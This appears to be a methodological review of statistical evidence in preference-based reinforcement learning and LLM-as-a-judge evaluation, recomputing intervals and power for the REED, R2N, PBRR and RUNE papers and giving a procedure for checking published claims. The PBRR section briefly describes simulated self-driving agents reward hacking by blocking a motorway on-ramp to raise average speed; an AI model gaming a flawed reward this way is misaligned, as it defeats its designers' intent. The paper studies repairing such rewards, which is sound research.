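Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model saves money on human labels, but it can badly distort comparisons between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used judges to mark answers as right or wrong on questions with known answers, and compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better. One judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction using the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind.

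The correction made the error worse because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a low value magnifies any mismatch between the models. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still excluded the true value.

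Fiedler's experiment used grades of single answers, but the lesson also applies to win rates. A correction estimated by comparing DPO with PPO may be wrong for a comparison of a new method with DPO, especially if the new method produces longer answers. Each comparison needs its own human labels, and a paper should report the judge's J with an interval. If J is close to zero, the paper should base its result on the human labels.

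### Ten thousand judgments of two models

More judgments, like more test questions, do not reduce training noise. Suppose we train one model with each method, and B's model wins 53% of 10,000 independent judgments. The interval for the win rate between these two models is 52% to 54%. If training noise makes the true win rate vary between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for the win rate between the two methods is about 47% to 59%.

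Splitting the same 10,000 judgments among ten separately trained pairs of models, with 1,000 judgments on new prompts for each pair, would narrow the interval to about 50.6% to 55.4% if B still averaged 53% (own calculations). This would require training 18 more models but no additional judgments.

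## Checking a published claim from its tables

Most papers report averages, error bars and run counts. A reader who doubts a published comparison can use these to calculate the difference between two methods and judge how strong a claim it supports, which is useful because readers usually can't repeat the training runs.

### The procedure

1. Find out what the researchers repeated. The captions or the appendix usually give a number of "seeds", "runs" or "trials". Check that each one is a separate training run and not another test of the same trained model.
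2. Find out what the ± sign or the brackets mean, and convert the number to a standard error. Divide a standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. Divide the half-width of a 95% interval by the multiplier for one average in the table below.
3. Rebuild the difference. Subtract the averages, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. Multiply the result by the table's multiplier for a difference to get the distance to each end of the 95% interval. If the two spreads are very unequal, use Welch's formula for the degrees of freedom.
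4. Multiply the same standard error by the last column. This gives the smallest true difference that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.
5. Count the comparisons across tasks, budgets, teachers and baselines, and allow for false positives.
6. Check whether the older method had the same tuning, whether the tasks need a learned reward and leave room for improvement, and whether the labels came from people.
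7. Write down the strongest claim that survives, including the baseline, the tasks, the label budget and the teacher.

| Runs per method | Interval for one average | Interval for a difference | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 2.9 |

We calculated all the multipliers, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. If a paper prints a p-value but does not explain its error bars, a reader can test each possible meaning of the bars to see which one reproduces the p-value.

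### REED: one weak result and a stronger average

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) introduce REED, a reward learning method that also trains part of the reward model to predict what happens after each action. This training needs no labels, so it can use everything the agent has experienced. REED has two versions, distillation and contrastive, which differ in how they score the predictions.

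On Cheetah-run, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, PEBBLE with 1,000 labels scored 0.87 (0.18) and PEBBLE with distillation REED scored 0.93 (0.20). According to the caption, the brackets show standard deviations over ten seeds. The scores are normalised returns (1 matches training on the true reward) averaged over the whole of training, so a method can score higher by learning faster even if its final agents are no better.

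The standard error of the difference is √((0.18² + 0.20²)/10), or 0.085. The difference is 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.24, so this result doesn't show that REED helps. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 or more, so REED would have had to score about 1.12, well above the score from training on the true reward. Reliably detecting a true gain of 0.06 would take about 160 runs per method (own calculations).

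With 50 labels, there was much more room for improvement. PEBBLE scored 0.35 (0.11) and distillation REED scored 0.63 (0.23). The difference is 0.28, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.45 (own calculation). But the appendix compares REED with its base algorithms in 480 combinations of task, budget, teacher, algorithm and version. If REED had no effect, about 24 of these would still look significant by chance (own calculations), and a reader could easily pick one of those 24.

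Averaging over all the budgets avoids that choice. The table below shows results for REED added to PEBBLE, with an error-free simulated teacher. It covers the contrastive version of REED because the distillation version broke down on the robot-arm tasks. Every budget counts equally within its task. REED needs a slightly different reward network, which processes states and actions separately at first, and Metcalf and colleagues tested that network alone on four of the tasks. The last column gives the network's average gain in those tests, which used slightly different budgets for the walking tasks. All entries are this report's calculations from the published averages.

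| Task | Budgets | Average gain from REED | 95% interval | Gain from the new network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 5 | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Cheetah-run | 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.23 | Not tested |
| Quadruped-walk | 6 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Button Press | 4 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Sweep Into | 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.12 |

Pooling supports a much stronger claim than the 1,000-label result does. The average gain over the five tasks is 0.19, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.22, but that interval applies only to these five tasks. A claim about similar tasks in general requires treating each task as a single observation, which gives a wider interval, from 0.01 to 0.36 (own calculations).

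The last column weakens the claim for the two arm tasks, where the new network alone gained at least as much as the whole of REED. These results therefore don't show that predicting the next state helps. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the new network makes no meaningful difference by itself, which is true of the two walking tasks but not of the arm tasks. The gain from REED also depends on the base algorithm. When REED was added to PrefPPO, the average gain was 0.03 on Cheetah-run and −0.01 on Walker-walk (own calculations).

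The abstract also claims that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. On Cheetah-run, distillation REED with 50 labels scored 0.23 below PEBBLE with 500 (interval −0.41 to −0.05). Contrastive REED's label saving, read off PEBBLE's curve as for SENIOR's fourfold claim, is about 4-fold on Cheetah-run, 6-fold on Walker-walk and 19-fold on Quadruped-walk (own calculations). A tenfold saving is a reasonable summary of these three estimates, which are imprecise and differ widely, but it doesn't hold on every task.

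Two tables in the paper also disagree. For Quadruped-walk with 50 labels, the main table lists 0.31 for contrastive REED and 0.83 for a rival method, MRN, while the appendix lists 0.83 for contrastive REED. The abstract also uses 83% for REED, so the main table probably has the two entries swapped. In the appendix, the two versions of REED have identical averages and standard deviations for all six teachers on Walker-walk with 1,000 labels, which looks like a copying mistake. Neither error changes the overall result, but comparing tables can catch such errors before a reader relies on a single number.

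Metcalf and colleagues tuned REED's own settings separately for each task but kept the published settings for the older methods. At most, the data support the claim that adding REED, tuned for each task, to PEBBLE improves learning on three walking and running tasks when a program gives error-free labels, mostly when there are few labels.

### R2N: a clear gap in a chosen setting

*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive many irrelevant inputs. On Cheetah-run, the agent receives 171 inputs, of which 17 are real and the rest, about 90%, are random numbers. The paper's method, R2N, starts by removing 80% of the connections from the inputs to the reward model and to the agent's own networks. During training, it repeatedly cuts the weakest remaining connections and grows new ones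 where they seem most useful.

With 1,000 labels from a simulated teacher, SURF combined with R2N scored 405.7 ± 18.4 and SURF alone scored 260.5 ± 10.7. These are means and standard errors over 14 training runs. The difference is 145, with a standard error of √(18.4² + 10.7²) = 21.3 and a 95% interval from 101 to 189. A reader who mistook the standard errors for standard deviations would get an interval from 133 to 157, about a quarter as wide. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 62 points, and the observed difference is more than twice that (own calculations).

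Muslimani and colleagues made 15 such comparisons, adding R2N to PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE (another extension of PEBBLE) on five tasks. R2N had a significantly higher final score in all 15. They used one-tailed tests, but all 15 results remain significant after doubling the p-values and applying Holm's correction (own calculation).

The paper describes Welch's t-tests, but most of its p-values fit an ordinary t-test with slightly larger standard errors than the printed ones. The printed errors probably come from calculating the variance with a divisor of n, the number of runs, instead of n − 1. This makes them about 4% too small with 14 runs, and correcting them changes the interval only slightly, to between 99 and 191. With five runs, they are 11% too small (own calculations).

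Five-run experiments on Cheetah-run show how much the advantage depends on the noise. The intervals in the table include the correction (own calculations).

| Share of noise inputs | PEBBLE with R2N | PEBBLE | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 710 | 765 | −56 | −111 to 0 |
| 20% | 757 | 737 | 20 | −100 to 141 |
| 50% | 737 | 678 | 59 | −42 to 159 |
| 70% | 598 | 474 | 124 | 31 to 218 |
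| 90% | 385 | 238 | 147 | 73 to 220 |
| 95% | 280 | 109 | 171 | 107 to 234 |

Without added noise, R2N may well make PEBBLE worse. The published p-value for that row is 0.975. Because the test is one-tailed for an advantage, a p-value this close to 1 suggests that R2N did worse, not just that it made no difference.

The noise also suited R2N because the extra inputs were independent random numbers. In a harder version, where the extra inputs imitated the values of real ones, PEBBLE with R2N scored 220.2 ± 26.5 on Cheetah-run and PEBBLE alone scored 93.9 ± 50.7. The published p-value is 0.001, but those numbers give an interval for the difference of about −14 to 266 (own calculation), which includes zero, so either the p-value or one of the printed numbers must be wrong. On Walker-walk, the two methods did about equally well in the harder version.

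PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE have no component for ignoring inputs, and they kept their default settings while R2N's came from a search. The paper also compares R2N with SET, an older technique that cuts connections in the same way but grows new ones at random. On Cheetah-run with 90% noise, PEBBLE scored 404 with SET and 385 with R2N, over five runs each. The large gap over plain PEBBLE is therefore good evidence for cutting input connections when most inputs are noise, but this task gives no evidence that R2N's way of choosing new connections is better than random growth. R2N clearly beat SET on Humanoid-stand, 155 to 44.

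### PBRR: three runs, then six more

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a human-written reward that is partly wrong. In its traffic task, rewarding average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway can go fast. The paper's method, PBRR, learns a correction to the written reward. In each round, a simulated teacher compares the current agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy.

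Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported their main results from three runs per method, with bands of one standard error. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval is 4.3 times as wide as such a band. They later ran PBRR and four rival methods six more times in each of the four environments, for a total of 120 new runs. The added runs lower the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect from about 3.1 standard deviations to about 1.4 (own calculations).

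| Claim | Runs per method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PBRR beats every rival in at least one round in the gridworld, pandemic and glucose tasks | 9 | Significant |
| PBRR beats every rival in at least one round in the traffic task | 9 | Not significant |
| PBRR matches or beats every rival at the full label budget in the pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks | 3 | The new runs stop earlier |
| PBRR needs its special loss function to perform well | 3 | No new runs |

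After the first round of labels, no rival significantly beat PBRR in any environment. From the second round on, PBRR's interquartile mean was at least as high as every rival's, including in the traffic task. This makes a hidden disadvantage unlikely, but it doesn't establish an advantage in that task.

"In at least one round" is a lenient standard, because every round gives PBRR another chance to win by luck. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues appear to call a difference significant only when the two methods' 95% intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they come from a bootstrap of nine runs on one task. Three of those runs are the original ones, which had already favoured PBRR, so reporting the six new runs separately would have given an independent check.

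The paper also claims that PBRR is more stable than its rivals, but the interquartile mean is a poor test of that, because with nine runs it would leave out two complete failures.

The tuning seems fair and, if anything, helped some of the rivals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched the same network sizes and learning rates for methods that repair a reward and methods that learn one from scratch. They also used the true reward to pick the best constraint for rivals that must stay close to the reference policy. The comparison with methods that learn from scratch is less even because those methods don't receive the written reward. However, one of the rivals that do receive it learns a correction, as PBRR does.

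In the gridworld, each round's 361 preferences come from comparing each of 19 episodes by the current agent with each of 19 by the reference policy, so they carry less information than 361 comparisons of different episodes. In the pandemic task, a program generated all 6,241 preferences in each round by comparing episodes of 192 steps. The evidence supports a claim that PBRR learns faster than these rival methods in three simulated environments, given a written reward that is wrong but informative. When the starting reward was a random network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the gridworld.

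### What eight papers report

The table below lists a small, hand-picked set of papers, so it can't show how common each practice is. One of them, *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), introduced RUNE, which rewards an agent for exploring situations where several reward models disagree. A reader can sometimes learn a lot from a single error bar, as RUNE's results show.

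With 10,000 labels on the Sweep Into task, PEBBLE's success rate was 0.8 ± 0.4 and RUNE's was 1 ± 0 (mean ± standard deviation over five runs). Success rates must lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible standard deviation with a mean of 0.8 is 0.4, if the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of runs. PEBBLE's results can only have that standard deviation if four runs succeeded every time and one always failed, so the whole difference between the methods is one failed run. If one of the ten runs was going to fail whichever method it used, there was a 50% chance that it would be a PEBBLE run (own calculations).

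| Paper | Year | Training runs | Error bars and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues | 2021 | 10 | 95% interval around the interquartile mean |
| SURF, Park and colleagues | 2022 | 5 | Standard deviation; no test with the main learning curves |
| RUNE, Liang and colleagues | 2022 | 5 | Standard deviation; no test with the main learning curves |
| REED, Metcalf and colleagues | 2024 | 10 | Standard deviation; no tests |
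| R2N, Muslimani and colleagues | 2025 | 14 in the comparison with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, 5 elsewhere | Standard error; one-tailed t-tests |
| PBRR, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 2025 | 3, later 9 | Standard error, later 95% bootstrap interval |
| *Video-Based Optimal Transport* | 2026 | 5 | Standard deviation |
| *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu | 2026 | 10 | Tests planned in advance, with Holm's correction |

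Most of this checking would be unnecessary if papers printed the final score of every run. For two methods with ten runs each, that is 20 numbers. Readers could then see the failed runs and compute whichever interval they prefer. They could also combine the scores with those from later studies that used the same code and tasks.
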